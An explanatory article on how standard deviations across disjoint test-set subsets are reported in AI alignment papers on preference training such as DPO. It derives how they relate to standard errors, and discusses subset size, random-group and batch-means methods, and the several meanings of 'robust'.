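# Standard deviations over disjoint test-set subsets in AI alignment studies, and what they show about robustness

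## What subset standard deviations are and why alignment papers report them

A subset standard deviation is a measure of spread reported with a language model's average score on a test. A researcher trains one model, scores its answers to a set of test prompts, splits the prompts into a few non-overlapping groups, and averages the scores within each group. The standard deviation of those group averages appears after a "±" sign in the results table. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, papers use this figure as an error bar when comparing training methods, and readers can easily take it as evidence that a result is robust. To judge whether it is, they need to know what affects the number, which requires some understanding of how the model is trained and scored.

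### Preference training

Preference training fine-tunes a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, an answer that a person or another model preferred, and an answer that was rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones. Then they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

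Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalised problem that RLHF tries to solve has a known best solution for any reward function. Turn that solution round and the reward becomes an expression in the language model's own probabilities, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. ($\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting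 model, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty.) Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. This is DPO. Each step of training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has the shortest description: DPO is binary logistic prediction, with a prompt and two answers as the input and the preference as the label.

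DPO has many variants. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and SimPO drops the frozen copy of the model. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, still call RLHF the dominant approach, then list several DPO variants and add one of their own. Researchers who propose another variant have to show that it beats earlier ones, often by a few percentage points, and an error bar is meant to help readers judge whether such a small gain could be due to chance.

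### What the tests measure

The usual metric is the win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. (This reference answer is unrelated to DPO's frozen reference model.) Keeping the reference answers fixed means that every model in a table is compared with the same answers. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, has 805 questions. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first version of AlpacaEval takes its reference answers from the older model Text-Davinci-003, while AlpacaEval 2.0 uses the same questions but takes its reference answers from a version of GPT-4.

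Win rates depend heavily on the opponent. Using data picked by their selection method, Deng and colleagues got a win rate of 91.68% from a 3-billion-parameter model against the old opponent, and 19.09% from an 8-billion-parameter model against the new one. *MixDPO* (2026) uses 425 sampled test prompts, and its opponent is a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), meaning training to imitate example answers. In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the model's summaries with the ones human raters had preferred. They also compared their method directly with DPO on 200 prompts, where the opponent was the DPO-trained model and there was no fixed reference answer.

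A second measure is the average reward score, for which a reward model rates each answer on its own. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) reports these averages for a small model, OPT-350M. On helpfulness prompts, the base model averaged −2.89 and the version trained with both SFT and DPO averaged −1.15, a clear gain. On harmful prompts, the base model averaged −3.60 and the SFT and DPO version averaged −3.68, which the paper calls competitive although it is lower. An error bar would help readers judge whether that 0.08 difference is meaningful.

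Safety studies count harmful answers instead. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports a harmful-answer rate, which is the share of 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories that the model answers harmfully, as judged by GPT-4. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a safety rate based on the classifier ShieldGemma-9B, which labels answers safe or unsafe. Most of its evaluations use 1,000 prompts, but one task uses 44 because the evaluation set contains no more.

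All of these are averages of item scores, which are the results on single prompts, so the same method works for each. An item score is 1 or 0 when it records whether an answer wins or is harmful, and a decimal number when it records a reward. The exception is the length-controlled win rate that AlpacaEval 2.0 also provides, which comes from a regression that corrects for judges' preference for long answers and is not a plain average.

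### From one trained model to "mean ± SD"

The whole protocol fits in six steps.

1. Train one model with the method under study.
2. Take $n$ test prompts that played no part in training and let the model answer each of them once.
3. Have the judge score every answer, which gives $n$ item scores.
4. Shuffle the prompts and deal them into $K$ disjoint subsets of $m$ prompts each, so that $n = Km$.
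5. Average the item scores within each subset, which gives $K$ subset means.
6. Report the average of the $K$ means (with subsets of equal size, this is the same as the average over all $n$ prompts) and, after the "±", their standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a subset mean from that average.

Suppose a model answers 600 prompts, and its win rates on the three subsets of 200 are 62%, 58% and 63%. The table entry is then 61.0 ± 2.6. The entry for a rival method is calculated the same way, also from a single model.

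Steps 4 to 6 only regroup existing scores, with no new model responses or judge evaluations. Shuffling the same 600 scores differently would change the 2.6 but not the 61.0.

The shuffle in step 4 is easy to overlook, but it affects the standard deviation. If the test file lists all the coding questions first and all the medical ones last, and the author cuts it into consecutive blocks, the spread will partly reflect how much better the model is at code than at medicine. Balancing the topics across subsets shrinks the spread. Neither choice is wrong, but they give different numbers, and readers can't tell from "SD across three subsets" which one a paper used.

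Researchers in neighbouring areas use similar protocols. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) examines which topics models write about when the prompt suggests none. To check that the findings did not depend on particular prompts, the study randomly split its prompts into two non-overlapping sets, each with three prompts of every style, and compared the resulting mix of topics, repeating this for ten splits. For the GPT-OSS models, the distance between the two mixes (where 0 means identical) averaged 0.0754, with a standard deviation of 0.0020. This is not quite a subset SD, because it is calculated over ten re-splits of the same prompts, but both methods compare one part of the prompt set with another.

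*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a study of a detector that tells real material from fake, used random halves as a baseline for noise. Two halves of 1,280 items each, drawn from the same pool of harmless real material, gave accuracies of 96.4% and 97.3%. The paper correctly attributes the gap entirely to sampling noise, since the halves differed only in which items were randomly assigned to each. A subset SD also reflects this sampling noise.

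The standard deviation (SD) across subsets depends on how large the subsets are. *RAS* (2026) scores a model's safety by how closely its internal activity lines up with a direction associated with refusing. Scores for single jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training) had an SD of 0.1470, while averages over eleven such prompts had an SD of 0.0415. The model and the pool of 200 prompts were the same in both cases, and the SD fell by a factor of three and a half because the groups were larger. These groups were drawn repeatedly from the pool and could overlap, but group size also affects the SD across disjoint subsets. A subset SD is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the subset size $m$.

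### Why split the test set

The main attraction of subset standard deviations is that they require only a few lines of code to split an existing test set. The obvious way to measure how much a result varies is to retrain the model with a different random seed (the number that sets the initialisation and the order of the data), but this takes a lot of computing time for large models. *Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026), which studies reinforcement learning for reasoning rather than preference training, lists one baseline run that took 49.21 hours on 32 graphics processors, or about 1,575 processor-hours. Five seeds would take nearly 7,900 processor-hours for that baseline alone. As a compromise, *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024) reports three rounds of training and evaluation for its best model only. It concedes that this might not count as statistical significance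 in the traditional sense, and cites the expense of doing the same for every model.

Conferences also encourage authors to report error bars. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, rejects submissions that don't include a checklist. One question on the checklist is whether the paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other information about statistical significance. Authors may answer "No" if they give a reason, and some do.

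Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, answered that error bars would be "too computationally expensive for LLM training". This is understandable, since the checklist's instructions give nearly the same sentence as an example of an acceptable "No". Deng and colleagues neither repeated their experiments nor reported significance, because they considered experiments with language models "costly and relatively robust". Such experiments are costly, but their robustness is an empirical matter that Deng and colleagues did not measure. The omission hardly matters for some of their results. On a summarisation test with 400 prompts, their selected data gave a win rate of 83.25% against 36.75% for the full training set, and ordinary noise would not produce a gap of more than 46 points. It matters a good deal for results such as those with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where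 the two length-controlled win rates were 50.20% and 49.99%.

Yang and colleagues also answered "No", citing the cost of training. They pointed to the method's success across several algorithms, model architectures and kinds of input as evidence of robustness. This is arguably better evidence than an error bar on a single setting, but it does not show whether any particular gap in their tables would reappear in a second run.

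A subset SD lets an author answer "Yes" to the checklist's question about error bars without running more experiments, and that answer can be honest. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors should state which source of variation the error bar captures and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate across repeats of the study with new prompts). A caption that met both requests might read, "Standard deviation across three random disjoint subsets of 200 test prompts; one training run, one answer per prompt, one judge."

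The danger is that researchers use the standard deviation over test subsets in place of a measure of variation between training runs, which takes more compute to obtain. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026), from a field with the same problem, distinguishes how much a result would change with another sample of test cases from how much it would change with another round of training. Researchers can estimate the first by resampling the cases they already have, but even a crude estimate of the second requires one more training run. An effect can hold up when researchers resample the test set and still be smaller than the difference between two models trained with the same recipe, in which case it reflects one training run rather than the method.

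### What "±" can stand for

Papers on preference training use the "±" sign for several quantities, and a reader who mistakes one for another can go badly wrong.

The most common textbook way to calculate a ± figure uses a formula, without subsets. In *KTO* (2024), which introduced the method of the same name, human judges compared the model's answers with those already in the dataset. KTO won 72.9% ± 5.3 of 214 comparisons. The 5.3 comes from a 90% binomial interval, which treats each prompt as an independent draw and estimates how far the win rate might lie from its true value.

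*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a different kind of standard deviation for significance testing. GPT-4 judged each response three times, and the "±" is the standard deviation of the three resulting win rates. One model has a helpfulness score of 0.787 ± 0.005. Such small values show that GPT-4's judgments are mostly consistent when it rereads the same responses, but not how much the results would vary with other prompts or a second training run. The paper therefore reads too much into them when it treats them as statistical support for its main claims. The table's caption adds to the problem by describing the figures as taken "across three random seeds", which most readers would take to mean three trained models.

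*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) trains models to see through mock politeness and repeats both evaluation and training. Sixty-two evaluations of the base model gave an average of 38.6 and a standard deviation of 1.7, with individual results from 34.3 to 41.7. The weights never changed, so the spread presumably comes from the model sampling a new answer each time. Three independent runs of one training recipe gave 65.1 ± 2.8.

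| Source of the spread | What varies | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint subsets | Which test prompts fall into a group | Trained model, answers, verdicts | Nearest relative: *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, with two non-overlapping prompt sets |
| All prompts as independent samples | Nothing in practice; a formula imagines a new draw of prompts | Trained model, answers, verdicts | *KTO*: 72.9% ± 5.3 (90% interval) |
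| Repeated decoding | The answers that the model samples | Trained model, prompts | *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*: SD of 1.7 over 62 evaluations |
| Repeated judging | The judge's verdicts | Trained model, prompts, answers | *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*: 0.787 ± 0.005 |
| Repeated training | The random seed, hence the weights and every answer | Training recipe, test prompts | *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*: 65.1 ± 2.8 over three runs |

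A label does not always show which row applies. Asadi and colleagues average their head-to-head win rates over ten random seeds but do not say what the seed changes. It could be the training, the sampling of answers or the choice of prompts. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) uses two conventions in one table. For SimPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it lists an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.8% with an "STD" of 1.2. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, it lists a win rate of 16.6% with a 95% interval from 15.1 to 18.0. Scores on single prompts differ by tens of points at such a win rate, so the 1.2 is almost certainly a standard error. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the first result is uncertain by about 2.4 points and the second by about 1.5, although they look equally precise at a glance.

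### Four meanings of "robust"

Robustness is stability under some change, so the word means little unless the author names the change. Four kinds of change are relevant when comparing preference-training methods.

- New prompts of the same kind. Would another 600 questions from the same source give about the same win rate? Random disjoint subsets bear on this question and on none of the others below. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* words its own conclusion with care: the findings are robust to the choice of prompts "within each prompt style".
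- A new training run. Would the same recipe with another seed produce a model that scores the same? This is what Deng and colleagues assumed, and what the three repeats in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* were meant to test.
- A new judge. In the KTO paper's human evaluation, KTO beat the fixed answers 72.9% of the time and DPO 62.1%, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was no longer significant. GPT-4 agreed with the individual human verdicts only about two times in three.
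- A new kind of prompt. One system in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* scored 59.3 under the standard test prompt and 74.5 under a prompt that matched the format of its training. That change of 15 points is several times larger than any "±" in the paper's account of its repeated runs.

Authors also use "robust" in other ways. Yang and colleagues call a method robust if it works with several algorithms and architectures. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) uses the word to mean insensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that a developer picks before training, such as the learning rate. It compared DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO, and found that the three performed nearly equally well at their best settings. Away from the best setting, DPO's performance dropped sharply, while the other two methods' performance did not. Subset SDs for the best model from each method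 would not have shown this difference.

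## What the standard deviation across subsets measures

The number after the "±" measures how much the win rate varies between small groups of prompts. The headline win rate is an average over all the prompts, so it varies a good deal less. The number therefore overstates the uncertainty in the headline win rate, even for a reader who only wants to know about new prompts of the same kind. A few lines of algebra are enough to correct it, and they also show that there was no need to split the test set.

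### From item scores to subset means

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. The researcher wants to know the model's mean score over that pool and estimates it with the mean over the $n$ questions in the test. Suppose the draws are independent and scores on individual questions have standard deviation $\sigma$ across the pool.

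Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of $m$ item scores has variance $m\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ to get a subset mean divides the variance by $m^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/m$. The standard deviation of a subset mean is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. The same argument for all $n$ prompts gives the full mean a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is its standard error. Since $n = Km$,

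$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Nobody knows $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ exactly, but the standard deviation of the $K$ subset means estimates it. With $\bar s_k$ for the mean of subset $k$ and $\bar s$ for the mean of all the scores, the subset SD and the standard error that follows from it are

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar s_k - \bar s)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{K}}$$

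So $S$ estimates how far a test of only $m$ prompts would typically land from the truth, and a reader has to divide it by $\sqrt{K}$ before it applies to the whole test. (The divisor $K-1$ matters when $K$ is small. The standard deviation function in NumPy, a common Python library, divides by $K$ unless told otherwise, and for three subsets this makes the result 18% smaller.)

The $\sigma$ in these formulas has two sources. Some prompts are harder for the model than others, and a model that samples its answers can do well or badly on the same prompt by luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. When a model answers each prompt once, both affect the item scores, and $S$ doesn't show how much of the variation comes from each.

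### Why a random split adds nothing

Miller calculates the standard error directly from the item scores $s_i$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar s)^2$$

For scores of 0 or 1, this is almost exactly $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$, so a reader can calculate it from the win rate and the number of prompts alone. The formula is wrong for fractional scores, but Miller points out that the technical report on the Llama 3 models used it for them, which tends to make the error bars too wide. It would also make them too wide for a win rate that counts ties as half a win, and it makes no sense for average rewards.

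The two routes to a standard error have an exact relationship. Averaged over every possible way of dealing the $n$ prompts into $K$ subsets of $m$, the squared subset SD equals the item-score variance divided by $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \frac{s^2}{m}$$

This follows from a result on random grouping by Duan (2021), in *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution*. Hold the item scores fixed and let only the shuffle vary. The scores in any two places of the shuffled list have a slightly negative covariance, $-s^2/n$, because a high score that has gone to one place is no longer available for another. Each subset mean then has variance $s^2(1/m - 1/n)$, and any two subset means have covariance $-s^2/n$. The expected squared gap between two subset means is

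$$2s^2\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}\right) + \frac{2s^2}{n} = \frac{2s^2}{m}$$

$S^2$ is the average, over all pairs of subsets, of half the squared difference between their means, so its expected value is $s^2/m$. This result depends only on dealing a fixed list of numbers into subsets at random, so the prompts need not be independent or come from a larger pool.

We can check this with four prompts that score 1, 1, 0 and 0, split into two pairs. Of the three possible splits, one puts both 1s in the same pair, which gives means of 1 and 0 and an $S^2$ of 1/2. The other two put a 1 and a 0 in each pair, which gives an $S^2$ of 0. The average $S^2$ over the three splits is 1/6, which equals the item-score variance of 1/3 divided by the subset size of 2. But no single split gives 1/6. Depending on the shuffle, a paper would report 0.50 ± 0.71 or 0.50 ± 0.00 for the same four answers.

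Splitting therefore adds only random variation from the shuffle. Averaging $S^2/K$ over all shuffles would give $s^2/n$, which can be computed directly from the item scores, but any one shuffle gives a value above or below it, often far off when there are only three subsets. Splitting is no more convenient either, because evaluation software already saves the item scores. *evalci* (2026), a small Python library, computes confidence intervals and significance tests from those tables of scores.

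### Two methods on 600 prompts

Suppose a researcher trains one model with each of two preference-training methods, A and B. Both models answer the same 600 prompts, and the researcher randomly splits the prompts into three subsets of 200.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates on the three subsets | 59%, 62%, 65% | 57%, 58%, 59% |
| Mean | 62% | 58% |
| Subset SD, in points | 3.0 | 1.0 |
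| Standard error from the subset SD | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Standard error from the item scores | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Subset SD to expect from a random split | 3.4 | 3.5 |

A paper would print these results as 62.0 ± 3.0 and 58.0 ± 1.0. The threefold difference in subset SD comes entirely from which prompts landed in which subset. B is no more consistent than A, though most readers would conclude from these figures that it is. A won 372 of its 600 comparisons and B won 348, so the item scores have standard deviations of 48.5 and 49.4 points, and both means have a standard error of about 2.0. Over all possible shuffles, B's subset SD would average slightly more than A's.

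When there are no ties, two models with the same win rate on the same number of prompts have the same item-score variance, and so the same expected subset SD, however different their answers are. A small "±" from a random split is therefore not evidence that a model behaves consistently across prompts.

The subset size, on the other hand, has a large and predictable effect. If the author had cut A's 600 scores into smaller groups, the table entry would have looked worse:

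| Subset size $m$ | Number of subsets $K$ | Expected subset SD | Divided by $\sqrt{K}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 12 | 6.9 | 2.0 |

The expected SD here is the square root of the average $S^2$. Halving the subset size multiplies the SD by about 1.4 and leaves the standard error unchanged. In *RAS*, the SD drops by a factor of 3.5 for groups of eleven prompts, which fits this pattern fairly well, since $\sqrt{11}$ is about 3.3.

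### Standard deviation or standard error

A reader who mistakes a subset SD for a standard error will, on average, think the result is less certain than it is. For method A, this mistake gives a 95% interval of 62 ± 5.9, while the item scores support 62 ± 3.9. The overstatement grows with the number of subsets, to a factor of about 3.5 with twelve, so dividing the same test set into more subsets makes the result look less certain. With only three subsets, the SD can easily fall below the standard error by chance. B's SD of 1.0, read as a standard error, gives an interval from 56% to 60%, but the correct interval is 54% to 62%.

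The opposite mistake is to take a standard error for a standard deviation. *Standard deviation and standard error*, a guide in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, gives an example where individual responses to a therapy had a standard deviation of 8.4 mmHg (the unit of blood pressure), while the standard error of the mean was 0.37. Anyone who read the 0.37 as the spread among patients would think the therapy did nearly the same for everyone. In a table of win rates, the same mistake makes a result look more precise than it is. If A's entry were 62 ± 2.0 and the 2.0 were a standard error, a reader who took it for a subset SD would divide by $\sqrt{3}$ and get a standard error of 1.2.

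Error bars labelled as standard deviations are sometimes standard errors. In an appendix, *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes the error bars on its win rates as "standard deviations over the evaluations sets", but the calculation treats each prompt as an independent sample, so they are standard errors. The same appendix uses "standard deviation" for the spread of win rates across choices of DPO's reference model, which is an ordinary standard deviation.

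Error bars also differ in how many standard errors they cover. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, quotes the guidance that NeurIPS expanded in 2024, which permits bars of one standard error if authors label them but favours two. Three papers could therefore report Method A's 62% with ± 3.0, ± 2.0 or ± 4.0, all accurately.

An SD is the right thing to report when someone will draw one more case and wants to know how far it may fall from the average. *error bars*, a set of machine-learning notes from the University of Edinburgh, recommends it for the scores of repeatedly trained models, because someone who retrains the method will get one model, not the average of many. It is hard to find a comparable use for the subset SD. It would help someone planning a new test with exactly $m$ prompts, but hardly anyone reading a table of methods is planning one.

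### Random groups and batch means

Researchers have long used grouping in fields where the simple item-score formula was unavailable or wrong. *A Short Prehistory of the Bootstrap* (Hall, 2003) describes an early case from 1943, when the government of Bihar, in India, asked the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis to survey its crops. Within each zone, Mahalanobis placed two batches of small plots independently of each other and sent separate teams to measure them. The gap between the two estimates reflected both the chance selection of plots and the field teams' mistakes.

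This was a stronger check than splitting one file of scores after the fact. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to use a different judge for each subset. When one judge scores every subset, a bias that raises all the scores equally leaves the SD across subsets unchanged.

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used a simplified version of the method. Deming (1963), in *On the Correction of Mathematical Bias by Use of Replicated Designs*, credits Mahalanobis with the original and John Tukey with the simplification. In one of his examples, a telephone company wanted to know the average cost of repairing certain devices on its poles. The estimate, about $86, was the total cost divided by the number of devices found, and both numbers would have differed in another sample of poles. One type of device was rare and came in clusters of up to 30, so $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ could not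 be used. Deming drew the sample as ten subsamples, left each one out in turn, and calculated a standard error from how much the ratio changed.

Statisticians now call the general technique the random-group method. It is still useful for surveys as complex as the one described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Retail Trade and Food Services Technical Documentation*. That monthly survey covers about 13,000 firms in 85 industry strata, the weight of a firm in the total ranges from 1 to 500, and estimates for missing answers make up nearly a third of the sales figure. A variance formula that covered all of this would be hard to derive. The Bureau instead assigns each firm to one of 16 random groups when it selects the sample and calculates the variance from the groups. According to *random group variance estimators for survey data with random hot deck imputation*, the groups have to reflect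 the original sampling design. If the survey sampled within strata, each group needs firms from all the strata.

Simulation researchers have a different problem. A program that simulates a queue produces a long series of waiting times, and each one depends on those just before it. Nelson (2011), in *Thirty Years of "Batch Size Effects"*, explains the standard remedy, called batch means. The analyst cuts the series into $k$ batches of consecutive values, averages each batch, and uses the variance of those averages just as in the formula for $S$ above. If the batches are long enough for their means to be nearly independent, then

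$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S^2}{k}\right] = \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad c = 1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{h}{n}\right)\rho_h$$

where $\rho_h$ is the correlation between values $h$ steps apart. The factor $c$ is what the simple formula misses. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8 that dies away geometrically, $c$ is about 9 in a long series, and the true standard error is three times $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The analyst gets this right without ever estimating the correlations. The price is fewer numbers to work with, since, as *The Batch Means Method* explains, larger batches are closer to independent but there are fewer of them. Schmeiser (1982), in *Batch Size Effects in the Analysis of Simulation Output*, found that having fewer than ten batches is costly and that going beyond thirty gains little.

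This method works only if the values stay in order. If the series is shuffled before it is cut into batches, the identity derived earlier shows that the batches give $s^2/n$ on average, which is the wrong answer the method was meant to avoid. Random subsets of test prompts have the same problem. Using only a few groups makes the estimate imprecise, and shuffling removes the benefit that would justify the imprecision.

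Grouping could still be worthwhile on a language-model test where many prompts paraphrase each other, provided that all versions of a prompt stay in the same group. It could also help with a statistic that has no simple formula, such as AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. Even then, the bootstrap is usually better, because it recalculates the statistic on many resampled versions of the test set and doesn't rely on a handful of groups. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary except for complicated estimators or sampling schemes like these.

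### A random split as a noise floor

Random splits do have one good use, as a baseline for splits based on meaningful attributes. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* tests whether a cloned-voice detector is influenced by what is said or who says it. The study split 10,240 audio clips by content, gender, age and region. It then split them once at random into halves with the same mix of content and of real and fake clips.

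| Split | Accuracy of the two groups | Difference in points, with 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 98.4%, 98.2% | +0.2 (−0.5 to +0.9) |
| Harmless or malicious content | 98.2%, 98.3% | −0.1 (−0.7 to +0.6) |
| Male or female speakers | 97.9%, 98.7% | −0.8 (−1.4 to −0.1) |
| Eastern or western United States | 98.7%, 97.7% | +1.0 (+0.3 to +1.7) |

Harmless and malicious clips differed no more than random halves did. The gaps by gender and region were larger, and their intervals exclude zero, so "agnostic" overstates the result. The study did show, as intended, that every gap lies within 2 points in either direction. The random halves were also used to check that this margin was demanding. Between the smaller random halves of 1,280 clips, the interval reached −2.7, so the comparison failed the test through noise alone.

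This use is sound because the small random gap only indicates what size of gap to ignore and isn't offered as evidence that the detector is robust. It may be slightly too small a baseline for the comparisons between speakers, though. Each speaker recorded many sentences, and splitting clips at random puts one person's clips in both halves, whereas splitting by region keeps them together. A few unusual voices in the West could therefore widen the regional gap without affecting the random one. Assigning whole speakers to halves at random would have given a fairer baseline.

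### Subsets cut by topic or source

For subsets cut by topic or source, real differences and noise enter the squared SD as separate terms. If $\mu_k$ is the model's true mean on topic $k$ and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of item scores within a topic, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}$$

with $\bar\mu$ for the average of the topic means. Suppose that method A's 62% conceals true win rates of 70% on coding questions, 62% on medical ones and 54% on everyday ones, with 200 prompts of each. The expected SD across topics is then 8.7 points, and noise alone would account for only 3.4. Larger subsets would shrink the noise but not the differences between topics.

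Dividing this SD by $\sqrt{3}$ gives 5.0, but the standard error for a test that always has the same three topics in equal shares is still about 2.0. The 5.0 would be relevant to how A might do on three new topics drawn from some wider range, though three topics are very little evidence for judging that.

Balancing the topics across subsets lowers the SD of a win rate only slightly compared with a plain shuffle. In this example, the expected SD falls from 3.43 to 3.40, because nearly all the variation in scores of 0 and 1 is between prompts on the same topic.

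A reader can often tell from the reported figures whether an author shuffled the test set before splitting it. For a win rate, the expected SD across random subsets is $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/m}$, which is 3.4 points for method A. A shuffled test set would almost never produce an SD of 8.7 points, so an author who reports one has probably split the test set by topic or left it in its original order.

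## What three or five small subsets can show

With three or five subsets, the SD is often far from its expected value, so readers learn very little from comparing two methods' SDs. In a small subset, one answer can also move the score by several points, and a rare failure may never appear.

### How precisely a few subsets determine an SD

Let $\sigma_m = \sigma/\sqrt{m}$ be the true SD of a subset mean. If the subset means are roughly normal, as they are for a 60% win rate on 200 prompts, then $(K-1)S^2/\sigma_m^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of $K-1$ squared, independent, standard normal values. Rearranging gives a 95% interval for the true SD:

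$$S\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma_m \;\le\; S\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

For three subsets, the two chi-square quantiles are 7.38 and 0.051, so the true SD could be from about half the observed SD to more than six times it. *Confidence interval of a standard deviation*, a guide from the statistics software company GraphPad, lists these multiples for various sample sizes and notes that most people are surprised by how wide the intervals are. The $t$ multipliers below come from Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution*.

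| Subsets $K$ | 95% interval for the true SD, in multiples of the observed SD | $t$ multiplier for the mean | Chance of an observed SD below half the true one | Ratio between two SDs needed for $p < 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4.30 | 22% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.78 | 9% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.26 | 1% | 2.0 |

A worked exercise from Montana State University shows how imprecisely three values estimate a standard deviation. Three experiments measured the density of bacteria on a surface, on a logarithmic scale, as 7.13, 7.40 and 7.21. The standard deviation is 0.139, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.072 to 0.872.

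This matters to anyone who uses an observed SD to plan a larger test. Lakens (2019) makes the same point about power analysis, which calculates how many observations a study needs. The number of prompts needed for a given precision grows with the square of the SD, so if the true SD is 6.3 times the observed one, the new test needs about 40 times as many prompts as planned.

The $t$ multipliers in the table are for readers who have only the $K$ subset means. They replace the usual 1.96 in a 95% interval for the overall mean, $\bar s \pm t\,S/\sqrt{K}$, because $S$ may be too small by chance. With three subsets, this interval is on average nearly twice as wide as the one readers could compute if the paper also published its item scores.

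*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how much the multiplier can matter. In a small DPO experiment, one version of the model was trained on prompts where the judges disagreed and the other on randomly chosen prompts. The first version scored higher with all three training seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The mean difference was 0.023, with a standard error of 0.011. A multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval of about 0.002 to 0.044, which excludes zero. The paper correctly used 4.30 and got an interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The spread here is between training runs, but the arithmetic for three subset means is the same.

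### Does a smaller SD mean a more robust method?

For three subsets, the chance that the observed SD falls below a fraction $c$ of the true one is $1 - e^{-c^2}$. In the 600-prompt example, method B had an SD of 1.0 where a random split should give about 3.5. An SD that low occurs by chance about 8% of the time, so a table with a dozen methods would probably contain at least one.

Method A's SD was three times method B's, so its variance was nine times as large. With three subsets per method, the F test, the usual test for comparing two variances, has 2 and 2 degrees of freedom and gives a two-sided $p$-value of 0.2. One SD would have to be more than six times the other to reach $p < 0.05$.

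Even the 0.2 is only a rough guide. The F test assumes normal and independent populations and is very sensitive to departures from normality (OpenStax, *Test of Two Variances*). Subset means from two models aren't independent if both models answered the same prompts, because a hard subset tends to lower both scores. That makes the two SDs closer than they would be if the means were independent, so the test's $p$-value is too high. But a random split of wins and losses doesn't need this test, because the win rates already imply nearly equal expected SDs for A and B.

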